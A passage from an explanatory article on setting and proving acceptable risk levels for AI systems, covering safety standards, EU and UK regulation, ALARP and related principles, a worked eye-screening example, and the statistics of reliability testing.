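# Risk management and safety regulation for reliable AI: setting, proving and keeping reference levels of performance

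## What do risk, safety regulation and reference level mean?

Risk management means repeatedly finding out how a product or activity could cause harm, judging how much that harm matters, and reducing it. Safety regulation is the law that requires firms to do this and to show the results to someone else, often before they can sell a product. Both developed around machines, medicines, railways and aircraft. Governments are now extending them to artificial intelligence (AI), which is used to read medical scans, drive cars, rank job applicants and answer questions.

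A reference level is the level of performance or risk that people use to judge whether a system is good enough, whoever sets it. Each of these fields needs one. "Reference level" is a working term; the laws use several other names for the same thing, and some laws do not specify a number.

In an invented example, a clinic uses a tool that screens photographs of the back of the eye for a disease that can destroy sight. A nurse takes the picture, the software returns either "refer" or "clear", and patients marked "refer" go to a specialist. The tool's reference level is to miss at most 1 in 100 of the patients who have the disease. If 10,000 people are screened and 500 have the disease, a tool that performs exactly at this level sends 5 of them home undetected, which is 1 in 2,000 of everyone screened.

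### Hazard, harm and risk

Most of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. In the eye clinic, the harm is lost sight, and the main hazard is a "clear" result for somebody who has the disease.

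Risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. This definition doesn't specify how to combine the two. Multiplying them is common, but it makes a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths equal to a one-in-a-thousand chance of one death, and many people would refuse to treat those alike.

ISO/IEC also break likelihood into three parts: exposure to the hazard, how often the hazardous event happens, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the eye tool, these are the number of diseased patients it screens, the rate of false "clears", and the chance that blurred vision or next year's photograph reveals the mistake. The developer controls only the rate of false "clears", but a clinic can lower the risk without changing the software by screening every year instead of every two years.

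Residual risk is the risk that remains after such measures, and it is never zero. Safety here therefore means "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and a tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Because the everyday meaning of safety can mislead, ISO/IEC advise standards writers to use "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". Calling a product safe means that its risk is within a limit that somebody set. ISO/IEC add that this limit needs review whenever new technology or knowledge makes a further improvement affordable.

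The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has the same definition of risk in its *Article 3*, but its duties also cover harm to fundamental rights, which can occur without physical injury, as when a hiring program turns away women. Britain's product safety regulator, OPSS, notes that harm can also include the failure to deliver a benefit.

### The risk management cycle

The best-known description of the process is ISO's *Risk management* (2018), usually cited by its number, ISO 31000. It applies to any organisation and any kind of risk. For the firm behind the eye tool the cycle would run like this:

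1. Scope, context and criteria. The firm decides what it is examining and in what surroundings, and writes down how much risk, and of what type, it will accept. The reference level enters here, before anybody has run a test.
2. Identification. Staff list what could go wrong, whether or not the firm controls the cause: blurred photographs, a new model of camera, a nurse who mixes up two files.
3. Analysis. They estimate how likely each event is, what would follow from it, how well existing controls work, and how far to trust the estimates.
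4. Evaluation. They compare the estimates with the criteria from the start. The firm may then do nothing more, keep its present controls, look for a treatment, analyse further, or reconsider what it was trying to do.
5. Treatment. The firm can drop the activity, remove the source of the risk, make the event less likely, soften its consequences, share the risk through insurance or a contract, or knowingly keep it. It then checks whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and if it is not, treats it again.
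6. Monitoring and review. Staff watch whether the treatments work and go on working, and feed what they learn back into the earlier steps.

Throughout, the firm consults the people whom the risk affects and keeps records. Although the steps are numbered, ISO describes the process as iterative in practice, and a treatment can bring new risks. For example, if the developers make the eye tool refer more people as a precaution, the queue for the specialist grows, and patients who have the disease wait longer.

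ISO 31000 defines risk more broadly than safety engineers do, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect may be good or bad, and the objectives are the organisation's. The treatments it lists include taking on more risk to pursue an opportunity and buying insurance, which protects the organisation's finances but does not reduce the harm to a patient who goes blind. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) objects to relying on existing international standards for the AI Act because, in its view, they tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act concerns risks to individuals.

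The product-safety tradition deals with this partly by ranking the treatments. Under the ISO/IEC guide, a safer design comes first, then guards and protective devices, and then information for the user, because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. For the eye tool, that would mean improving the model first, then adding a second human reader, and then putting a warning in the manual. CEN's *AI Risk Management*, a draft European standard, also focuses on the product. Under it, providers (those who develop a system or put it on the market) identify the system's hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, control those risks, and check that the controls work.

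ISO 31000 is also only advice, and ISO says it cannot be used for certification. An ISO committee draft will eventually replace the 2018 edition. The AI framework from NIST, the American standards institute, is voluntary too.

### What regulation adds

A firm that follows ISO 31000 sets the risk criteria, estimates the risks and assesses its own work, but much of the harm from a bad decision may fall on other people. Regulation changes who has influence over these decisions and what happens to a firm that makes a bad one.

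The first addition is a legal duty. *Article 9* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a documented risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The steps are close to ISO's, but a provider that skips them will break the law once the duties apply. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed that date.

The next step is approval, or at least a check, before sale or use. In EU product law this is called conformity assessment, and either the provider or an outside body carries it out, depending on the product. Railways use an independent check. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), a company that makes a significant change to the railway runs the risk management process itself, and a separate assessment body examines both how the company ran the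 process and the results. The assessment body may even be part of the same organisation, provided it is competent and independent.

Regulators can inspect products after they are sold. The British government's plans for self-driving vehicles, in its consultation *Automated Vehicles*, include powers to monitor safety data and enforce compliance, along with an independent investigation function. Regulators can also have a product withdrawn or recalled. Under the AI Act's definitions, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall gets a system back from its users or puts it out of service. Disabling the software counts as a recall. The Act also has a separate chapter on penalties.

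### Reliability, effectiveness and safety

Reliability means consistently performing as specified for a stated time under stated conditions. Effectiveness means producing the intended benefit in actual use. People tend to confuse both with safety. A good product usually has all three, but the eye tool can lack any one of them while having the other two.

Suppose the tool's server goes down two mornings a week, though its specification allows only one morning a year. On those mornings trained staff read the photographs accurately themselves, so every diseased patient still reaches a specialist in time. The tool is unreliable, but its failures only make more work for the staff and don't harm patients.

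Now give it perfect uptime and let it miss only 1 diseased patient in 200, month after month, in a region where the wait for a specialist is two years. Patients collect their referrals and lose their sight in the queue. The software does everything in its specification and makes nobody worse off, and it is useless. (A regulator who took the OPSS note on lost benefits literally might count this as harm, so the border between effectiveness and safety depends on how widely one defines harm.)

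In the last case, the queue is short and the software performs to specification, but a few of the photographs show a tumour. The developers trained the tool on only one other disease, so it returns "clear" for these photographs. Some of these patients had noticed something wrong, but they cancel their doctor's appointments because of the result. The tool is reliable, and effective against the disease it screens for, but it is also dangerous because nobody wrote this hazard into the specification.

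### Reference levels and their other names

A reference level of "at most 1 in 100" must also specify the measure (missed disease), the denominator (patients who have the disease) and the conditions (which patients, cameras and clinics). The eye tool's level limits only missed disease, so software that returned "refer" for every photograph would meet it while sending all 9,500 healthy people in the example to a specialist. A serious specification would add a second level for false alarms.

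It is also a level of performance, and converting it to a level of risk requires more facts. Suppose that for every 10,000 people screened, 5 with the disease leave undetected, and one of those five loses their sight before anybody notices. The residual risk is then one person blinded per 10,000 screened. If the disease were half as common, the same software would leave half the risk.

The AI Act uses more than one term for a reference level. Under *Article 9*, the provider must reduce residual risk until it is "judged to be acceptable", and must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand. The article gives no figure and does not make clear who judges whether the risk is acceptable. Under *Article 15*, the provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. Because a provider can easily meet a low declared accuracy,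 the separate requirement that the level be "appropriate" is important.

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, ministers must frame their safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and so that road safety is better with them than without. That section is not yet in force. The rail Regulation uses "risk acceptance criteria" and includes some numbers. It defines a "highly improbable" failure as one that occurs at most once in a billion operating hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous running.

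An acceptance criterion is the rule for deciding whether a residual risk or a test result is good enough. For the eye tool, it might be the maximum number of misses allowed in a trial of a given size before the developers must conclude that the tool falls short of 1 in 100.

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for studies of medical tests, defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. For the eye tool, it could be the verdict of three specialists on each photograph. Researchers compare the tool's results with those verdicts to calculate sensitivity, the share of diseased patients whom the test flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it clears. A reference level is different from a reference standard because it sets how many errors the tool may make. A miss rate of at most 1 in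 100, for example, is a sensitivity of at least 99%. The choice of reference standard still affects the score. If the specialists decide to count only advanced disease, which is usually easier to see, the measured sensitivity will probably rise although the software has not changed.

In the rail Regulation, a reference system is an existing system that has proved acceptably safe in use and that engineers compare new ones with. In the eye clinic, the counterpart would be the human readers who did the screening before the tool arrived. Their record might suggest a reference level, which is a number with conditions attached, whereas a reference system is a working arrangement of people and equipment.

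### Why learned software is harder to hold to a level

Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows. Developers of a learned system instead write a training procedure, which adjusts a very large number of internal values until the system's outputs fit a collection of examples. The system's behaviour comes from the data, and there may be no readable rule behind a given answer.

Rail engineers use the term systematic failure for one that recurs whenever a certain combination of inputs or conditions comes up. All software fails in this way. In an ordinary program, an engineer can usually find the faulty line, correct it and work out which other cases the correction affects. The eye tool has no faulty line to find, so if it misses disease in patients with cataracts, perhaps because few of the training photographs showed cataracts, the developers will learn this only by counting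 misses among those patients.

The inputs are open-ended as well. A payroll program takes hours and a tax code and can reject anything else, but photographs vary with the lens, the light, the patient's age and any other illnesses, and no test can cover every combination. Developers test on a sample, and the results apply to another clinic only to the extent that it resembles the sample. Even for conventional medical tests, Bossuyt and colleagues treat it as well established that sensitivity and specificity vary between settings, depending on how patients present and which tests they have already had. A blood test at least measures a known substance, whereas a learned system may have picked up on something that happened to accompany the disease in the training data, such as the tint of one hospital's camera.

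The system can also change with each update. Retraining may alter values throughout the model, so a version that is better on average can be worse for one make of camera, and the old version's test results no longer show how the new one performs. Some systems keep learning after they are sold, and *Article 15* requires their developers to guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape later inputs. The eye tool could easily create such a loop. Patients marked "clear" never see a specialist, so nobody records the cases the tool missed, and the next round of training data contains only the disease that the tool could already detect.

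Large conventional programs also receive inputs that nobody tested, and updates often break them. The main difference with learned software is that developers can't read the code to find out why a failure happened.

Car engineers rate the failure of each part by its severity, how likely it is to lead to an accident, and how easily a driver could still avoid one. Brakes therefore have to meet stricter requirements than warning lamps. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, an opinion piece by a member of the European working group on AI standards, dates from the period of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It argues that nobody can run this analysis on a language model, because the model's capabilities are not fully known and so the worst case has no bound, because it has few separable parts to rate, and because the humans who might catch an error are less and less involved.

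How much of this applies to an AI system depends on how broad its uses are. A doctor can list the worst outcomes of the eye tool, and the clinic decides how many chances a human gets to catch a mistake. The main unknown is how often the tool misses disease, which a trial can estimate. For a model that writes code, gives medical advice and operates other software, even the list of hazards is incomplete.

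## How is the acceptable level of safety or performance chosen?

Someone has to decide how much harm people ought to accept from a product, because no test can show this. Since the 1940s, courts, engineers and governments have developed several principles for making that decision. According to *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), regulators mostly work from three ideas, alone or combined. They set a limit on the risk anyone should have to bear, weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents, or require the best protection that current technology can give. Transport regulators often use a simpler method, comparing the new system with one that people already accept.

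### Absolute numerical targets

FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on the systems of large aircraft, sets a reference level, the "allowable probability", for each severity of failure. The worse the consequences of a failure, the rarer it must be. A failure that slightly adds to the crew's workload may happen about once in 1,000 flight hours, one that causes passengers physical distress about once in 100,000, and one that kills or seriously injures a few people about once in 10 million. A catastrophic failure, which kills several people and usually destroys the aircraft, may happen at most about once in a billion flight hours.

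The billion comes from a rough calculation that British regulators made for Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. Adding up the probability of every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic ways to fail and gave each an equal share:

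1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

All three inputs are round numbers, and the result depends on them. If an aircraft had 1,000 possible failures of this kind, each just within its limit, its systems alone would cause one catastrophe per million hours, which equals the total accident rate the regulators started from.

The FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed under this guidance have had an acceptable record, but it adds many qualifications. The figure covers only failures whose frequency engineers can control statistically, and it is not a target for the accident rate. A favorable calculation is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. Much of the protection comes from a non-numerical rule that, with rare exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe. In practice, this rule forces designers to include backups.

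Chemical plants and factories use the four safety integrity levels (SILs) defined in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. An engineer estimates how often an accident would happen without the safety system and compares this with the tolerable frequency. The ratio between them determines the level. Suppose a tank would burst once in 10 years without an automatic shut-off, and once in 50,000 years is tolerable. The shut-off must cut the risk 5,000-fold, so it may fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 3.

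| Level | Chance of dangerous failure each time the system is needed | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

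An eye-screening tool that misses 1 in 100 diseased patients would be on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

Somebody has to choose a tolerable frequency before a safety integrity level (SIL) can be calculated, so the SIL doesn't settle what is acceptable. SILs also suit software poorly. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from the records of similar valves, but new code has no such record, so they follow the development process that the standard prescribes for the level. A firm can then claim that its software is SIL 3 because it used the process for SIL 3 software, although this is little evidence of how often the software fails.

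Another absolute target, minimum endogenous mortality, comes from German railway engineering and starts from the natural death rate. In rich countries people are least likely to die between the ages of about 5 and 15, and the railway standard EN 50126 put their risk at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system is usually allowed to add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year, on the assumption that a person uses about twenty such systems. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, 2023) lists the principle among the criteria from other industries considered for self-driving cars. The figure of twenty is a guess, like Concorde's 100 failures. The principle also ignores benefits, so it would allow a vaccine the same added risk as a fairground ride.

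### Costs, benefits and what is "reasonably practicable"

A cost-benefit test sets no fixed limit on risk. A firm adds a precaution if the harm it prevents is worth more than the precaution costs, so the firm has to put a price on harm. In 2001 HSE used about £1 million for preventing one death, the figure British road planners used, and twice that for a death from cancer. The £1 million figure means that an average person would pay about £10 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, not that a particular person's life is worth £1 million. If 100,000 people each paid £10, they would spend £1 million and could expect one fewer death among them.

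HSE's main objection to relying on this test alone is that it sets no upper limit on risk. If precautions are expensive enough, a worker may face any degree of danger. The result also depends on how future benefits are valued. British analysts at the time discounted them by 6% a year, while HSE raised the value of safety by 4% a year as incomes grew. Together, these rates made preventing a death in twenty years count for about two-thirds as much as preventing one immediately, so the test gave less weight to preventing diseases that develop slowly.

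British law tilts the comparison towards safety. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the court held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost in money, time or trouble is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This is the test behind "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. As a formula, a firm may leave out a precaution only if

cost of the precaution > D × value of the harm it prevents

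where D is greater than 1. HSE gives no standard value for D, which depends on the circumstances. It does rule out one popular argument, that the firm cannot afford the precaution.

HSE combines this test with two boundaries, which it calls tolerability limits. Barring exceptional cases, a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits if the yearly chance of death is above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom somebody else imposes the risk. Below 1 in a million a year, the risk is "broadly acceptable", and HSE does not usually ask for further precautions, although the duty to take reasonably practicable ones still applies. Between the two boundaries, a risk is tolerable only if it is ALARP.

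The upper limits come from HSE's 1992 document on nuclear power stations, which noted that the same limits need not apply to every industry because people accept some hazards more readily than others. HSE also concedes that the limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, the risk of death at work in British construction was about 1 in 21,000, some twenty times below the limit. HSE may still act when the average risk is under the "broadly acceptable" line. Domestic gas was under it, killing about 1 in 1.5 million people a year, but HSE still pursued landlords who skipped cheap safety checks on heaters. Companies use the numbers widely, though *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by the consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises both the targets and how they are applied.

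The weakness of ALARP is that nobody knows the acceptable level of risk in advance. The regulator has to judge each case, often from the firm's own estimates of what a precaution would cost. The acceptable level also changes over time, because a risk stops being acceptable once a precaution against it becomes cheap. Improvements to AI systems can get cheaper within months, so a firm would have to repeat the comparison of cost and risk often.

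### As far as possible, given the state of the art

A stricter rule ignores cost and requires the best protection that current technology offers. HSE objects that a maker of wooden furniture would then have to keep its factory as clean as a medicine factory. European and Canadian regulators of medical devices have nevertheless moved from ALARP towards "as far as possible". A manufacturer can still leave out a precaution that would add nothing, such as a second alarm for the same fault, or one that would displace a better precaution. Lawyers dispute how far similar wording in EU law allows cost to be considered.

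The rule suits a mature industry, where the best available product is already fairly safe. In a new field, even the best product may be unsafe, so a firm can match its best competitor and still sell a product that hurts many people.

### Comparison with what people already accept

French law requires a new driverless road transport service to be at least as safe overall, for users, staff and third parties, as the existing level or as systems that provide comparable services. The principle is called GAME, from "globalement au moins équivalent" ("overall at least equivalent"), and was previously called GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good". The comparison must take account of good engineering practice, experience with those systems and the traffic conditions expected on the route. The current wording is in the *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025),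 published by STRMTG, the French state's technical service for cable and guided transport. STRMTG traces the legal duty for urban guided transport, such as metros, to a decree of 9 May 2003.

An operator can show this by following existing regulations and technical standards, by analysing how the new system differs from an accepted one, or by studying the risks in detail. The operator can combine these methods, using different ones for different parts of the system. If no comparable system exists, the operator needs a specific safety study. STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) includes a method for setting numerical targets and an annex of reference accident data, so the French rule still relies on absolute numbers when a system is really new.

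EU rail law offers a similar choice. Under a recital that Lexploria reproduces, a company that makes a significant change to the railway can choose whether to apply codes of practice, compare the change with similar parts of the railway, or estimate the risk explicitly.

Comparing a new system with the old one avoids the question of what a life is worth and stops safety from getting worse. But it allows whatever risk the old system had, even if people tolerated that risk only because nothing better existed. Because the French rule applies to the overall level of safety, it also seems to allow a new service to be more dangerous for pedestrians if it is sufficiently safer for passengers.

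The acceptable level for AI is often set by comparison with human performance. Cieslik and colleagues describe growing interest in a "positive risk balance", under which self-driving vehicles must do better statistically than human drivers. The principle doesn't specify which human drivers to compare against. An average over all drivers includes people who are drunk or asleep, whereas British law refers to a careful and competent driver. A machine can also do better than the human average and still make mistakes that hardly any human would make.

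### The eye-screening tool under six principles

These principles give very different answers for the same product. The eye clinic again screens 10,000 people a year, of whom 500 have the disease, and one in five missed patients goes blind. The yearly risk of blindness from a missed case, for each person screened, is therefore

500/10,000 × miss rate × 1/5 = miss rate ÷ 100

All the other inputs are invented too:

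- One trained reader working alone misses 5 in 100 diseased patients. The clinic currently uses two readers for every photograph, and together they miss 2 in 100.
- The basic version of the tool also misses 2 in 100. More training data would bring this down to 1 in 100, for £100,000 a year. Better cameras would then bring it to 1 in 200 for a further £250,000, and a specialist who checks every photograph would bring it to 1 in 500 for £600,000 on top. These prices include the extra appointments that false alarms cause.
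- Preventing one case of blindness is worth £200,000, and a cost is grossly disproportionate when it exceeds three times the benefit.
- The absolute target is at most one person blinded per million screened.

At a miss rate of 2 in 100, two people a year go blind. The extra training data prevents one of these cases, a benefit worth £200,000 at a cost of £100,000, so it passes the cost-benefit test. The cameras prevent half a case a year, worth £100,000, at a cost of £250,000. They fail an ordinary cost-benefit test but pass under ALARP, because the cost is only two and a half times the benefit. The specialist prevents another 0.3 cases a year, worth £60,000, but costs ten times that amount, so only the state-of-the-art principle requires hiring one.

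| Principle | Highest acceptable miss rate | Missed patients a year |
|---|---|---|
| As good as one human reader | 5 in 100 | 25 |
| As good as the existing system | 2 in 100 | 10 |
| Cost-benefit comparison | 1 in 100 | 5 |
| ALARP | 1 in 200 | 2.5 |
| State of the art | 1 in 500 | 1 |
| Absolute target | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 |

The strictest level is 500 times stricter than the loosest, and no available version of the tool meets it. The table omits minimum endogenous mortality because that criterion is measured in deaths.

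Small changes to the inputs change the results. If preventing a case of blindness were worth £600,000, the cost-benefit test would also require the better cameras, giving the same level as ALARP.

The principles can also contradict each other. Suppose the health ministry applied HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public to blindness. The highest acceptable miss rate would be 1 in 100, so the clinic's present readers would be unacceptable, yet a tool only as good as them would satisfy the French rule. Closing the clinic for that reason would be perverse, because without screening 100 of the 500 diseased patients would go blind each year, and even the loosest level in the table prevents 95 of those cases. HSE designed its limits for dangers that an activity creates, such as those from a chemical plant beside a housing estate. A screening tool does harm mostly by failing to remove a danger that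 already existed, and for products like that it makes more sense to compare the product with the realistic alternative than to set a fixed ceiling.

### Who should choose?

In nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, public agencies commonly define acceptable risk, and companies must prove they stay within it. Behrens and Özcan concluded this in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a comparison of the four industries for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. American nuclear operators, for example, must keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year, and the French limit is ten times stricter. Food agencies set maximum pesticide residues. Drug regulators require trials and then decide whether the benefits to patients outweigh the risks. Within one country, all companies of the same type face the same rules, and an agency that issues licences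 can usually revoke them.

The regulator's role in choosing the acceptable level varies between countries and industries. A British nuclear operator submits a safety case, a structured argument that the risk from its plant is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and the regulator judges each plant separately. Danish and Japanese drug regulators weigh benefit against risk one product at a time. Australia's aviation authority relies more on individual safety cases than its American and European counterparts do, partly so that it can deal quickly with new technology such as drones. In all these systems the agency makes the final decision, but the company often makes the first argument about what is good enough.

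Behrens and Özcan found that in late 2024, developers of the most advanced AI models voluntarily set their own definitions of acceptable risk and decided how to measure it. Most of the definitions were loose, and they differed between companies.

Behrens and Özcan want decision-makers to choose the acceptable level of risk together with groups that represent the people affected. They point out that only a ban reduces a technology's risk to zero. Every other level accepts some harm in return for some benefit, and they call the choice between levels largely a "judgment call". The tenfold gap between the French and American reactor limits supports this view, since the physics is the same in both countries. The eye clinic example also supports it, because the £200,000 and the factor of three are opinions about what sight is worth. The patients who might go blind have a better claim to a say in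 those figures than the firm that would save the money.

Britain has based a safety limit on a political decision. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regards an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. This criterion derives from a study of the installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the study's reports, ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements, and HSE based its criterion on that judgment. Parliament's involvement did not make the number more scientific, but it allowed residents who disagreed to hold elected politicians responsible.

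Developers can reply that an agency may have the right to choose a level without knowing enough to choose a workable one. Perhaps only the people who built a new system know which measures track harm and what is achievable. A ministry that insisted on 1 miss in 10,000 would keep every version of the eye tool off the market. Regulators sometimes accept this point. The FAA exempts emergency slides and cabin lighting from its probability rules because it could not define suitable evacuation scenarios, and asks for particular design features or reliability tests instead. According to Cieslik and colleagues, a United Nations working group on automated vehicles decided not to prescribe manoeuvres or values, to avoid hampering the technology at an early stage.

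This reply is convincing about measurement but much less convincing about acceptability. A developer who knows exactly how often the tool misses disease has no special insight into how many missed patients are too many, and loses sales if the limit is strict. Behrens and Özcan point out that for advanced AI, even the developers' knowledge is limited.

One solution is to divide the decision. A health ministry could require that missed disease blind no more than 1 in 10,000 people screened. The developer and the clinic, who know how common the disease is and how fast it progresses, would then convert this limit into a maximum miss rate of 1 in 100. The Concorde regulators did much the same when they turned an accident rate into a limit for each failure.

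However, the conversion also involves choices. A developer who assumes that the disease is half as common can justify twice the miss rate, and an average over all patients can hide a much worse rate in one group. The public body therefore has to check the developer's calculations, which requires honest information from the developer. Behrens and Özcan cite the two Boeing crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed more than 300 people. Boeing had not shared critical information about the risks of an automated flight control feature with regulators or pilots. Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure had been in the FAA's guidance for decades before the crashes.

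## How much testing shows that a system meets its level?

Suppose the ministry has set the limit at 1 miss in 100 diseased patients, and the developer of the eye tool has to show that the tool meets it. Even a trial in which the tool catches all of 100 diseased patients would not prove this, because a tool that misses 2 in 100, twice the limit, would also catch all 100 about 13% of the time by luck.

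### The zero-failure rule

If a system fails in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers commonly choose n so that a system exactly at the limit would get through at most 5% of the time, and they call this 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The shortcut works because ln 0.05 is almost −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. For a limit of 1 in 100, the shortcut gives 300 and the full formula 299. The eye tool therefore needs a trial with 299 diseased patients and no misses. Since only 5% of people who come for screening have the disease, the developer has to screen about 6,000 to find 299 who do. Specialists have to examine all 6,000 to identify any patients the tool missed.

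The 95% is the chance that a tool exactly at the limit will fail the trial. It doesn't mean that a tool which passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. A developer who puts twenty versions through the trial, each exactly at the limit, can expect one to pass.

The rule also rejects good tools. If the true miss rate is 1 in 200, twice as good as the ministry requires, the chance of no misses among 299 patients is 0.995^299, or 22%. The tool fails the other 78% of the time. The remedy is a bigger trial that allows a few misses:

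| Misses allowed | Diseased patients needed | People screened | Chance that a tool with a miss rate of 1 in 200 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5,980 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 9,460 | 32% |
| 5 | 1,050 | 21,000 | 57% |
| 12 | 1,950 | 39,000 | 81% |

The developer has to pick a row before the trial starts. A developer who plans for no misses, sees one, and then extends the trial to 473 patients gives a bad tool two chances to pass.

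These numbers also apply only to the average patient. If 1 in 10 diseased patients has cataracts, and the ministry wants the same assurance for that group, the developer needs 299 diseased patients with cataracts and must screen about 60,000 people to find them.

Ten photographs of one patient provide less evidence than ten independent trials, because whatever confuses the tool in one photograph is probably present in the others. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, worked out what a cautious assessor can claim when test results may be linked in this way. They found that assuming independence was safe in some cases but not all, and that each additional failure greatly increased the testing required.

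The level of detail in the records also matters. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. If the log shows only that the monitor made four mistakes, an assessor can't tell whether it braked needlessly or failed to brake. They found that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can reach "dangerously optimistic conclusions". A more detailed log still requires judgement, since a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the braking was necessary.

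### When failures are too rare to count

The rule of 3/p is manageable for the eye tool because the limit is fairly loose. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, applied the same formula to road deaths, treating each mile as a trial. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

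A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a single death on the way would mean starting a longer test.

Even this would show only that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers. If the cars are actually 20% safer, Kalra and Paddock estimate that the developer would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of proving that they are safer at all, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. Driving 11 billion miles would take the same fleet some 500 years. If the cars are only 5% safer, the distance is 215 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars do no worse than human drivers on that measure.

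Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to measure safety accurately until a great many driverless vehicles are on the road. Today's fleets are far larger, and their crash records now provide evidence about safety, but the vehicles drove most of their miles after release. The human benchmark also changes, and the American traffic death rate fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013.

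Showing that a system meets aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion flight hours, takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method avoids this problem for software, including models that extrapolate from how quickly programmers find and fix bugs.

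Engineers avoid such long tests for hardware by using several computers and multiplying their probabilities of failure. If three computers each break down once in 1,000 hours, and for unrelated reasons, all three will break down in the same hour about once in a billion hours. A few thousand hours of testing per computer can support that claim. But three copies of one program contain the same bugs, so they fail together. Butler and Finelli also doubted that separately written versions fail independently, since different programmers can make mistakes on the same difficult case.

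The aviation limit excludes software faults, as Littlewood and Strigini note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. For those faults, aviation relies on DO-178, a standard for how firms develop and check code. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard that defines safety integrity levels (SILs) highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4 software, but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

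### A certificate in two stages

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage method for measuring an AI system's failure rate, which they think regulation lacks. In Stage One, a public authority sets the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. In Stage Two, the developer uses two statistical methods, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate. The system gets its certificate only if the bound is no higher than the acceptable rate.

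The value judgement is public and comes before the test, so a developer can't adjust the limit to fit the result. An outside body can repeat the test without seeing the code, and the same test can be run again on an updated system. These advantages don't show whether Stage Two can produce the number.

Levy and Perl use the symbol δ for two different things. In Stage One, it is the acceptable failure rate, such as one in a billion. In RoMA, it is a confidence threshold, such as 60%, above which a wrong answer counts as a failure. The rest of this account uses "acceptable failure rate" and "confidence threshold" instead of the symbol.

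Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, designed the method for image classifiers, which give each possible label a confidence score. It works on one input at a time:

1. Take a photograph and make about 1,000 copies with random changes to the pixels, none larger than a fixed size.
2. Run the copies through the network and record, for each, the highest confidence that it gives to any wrong label.
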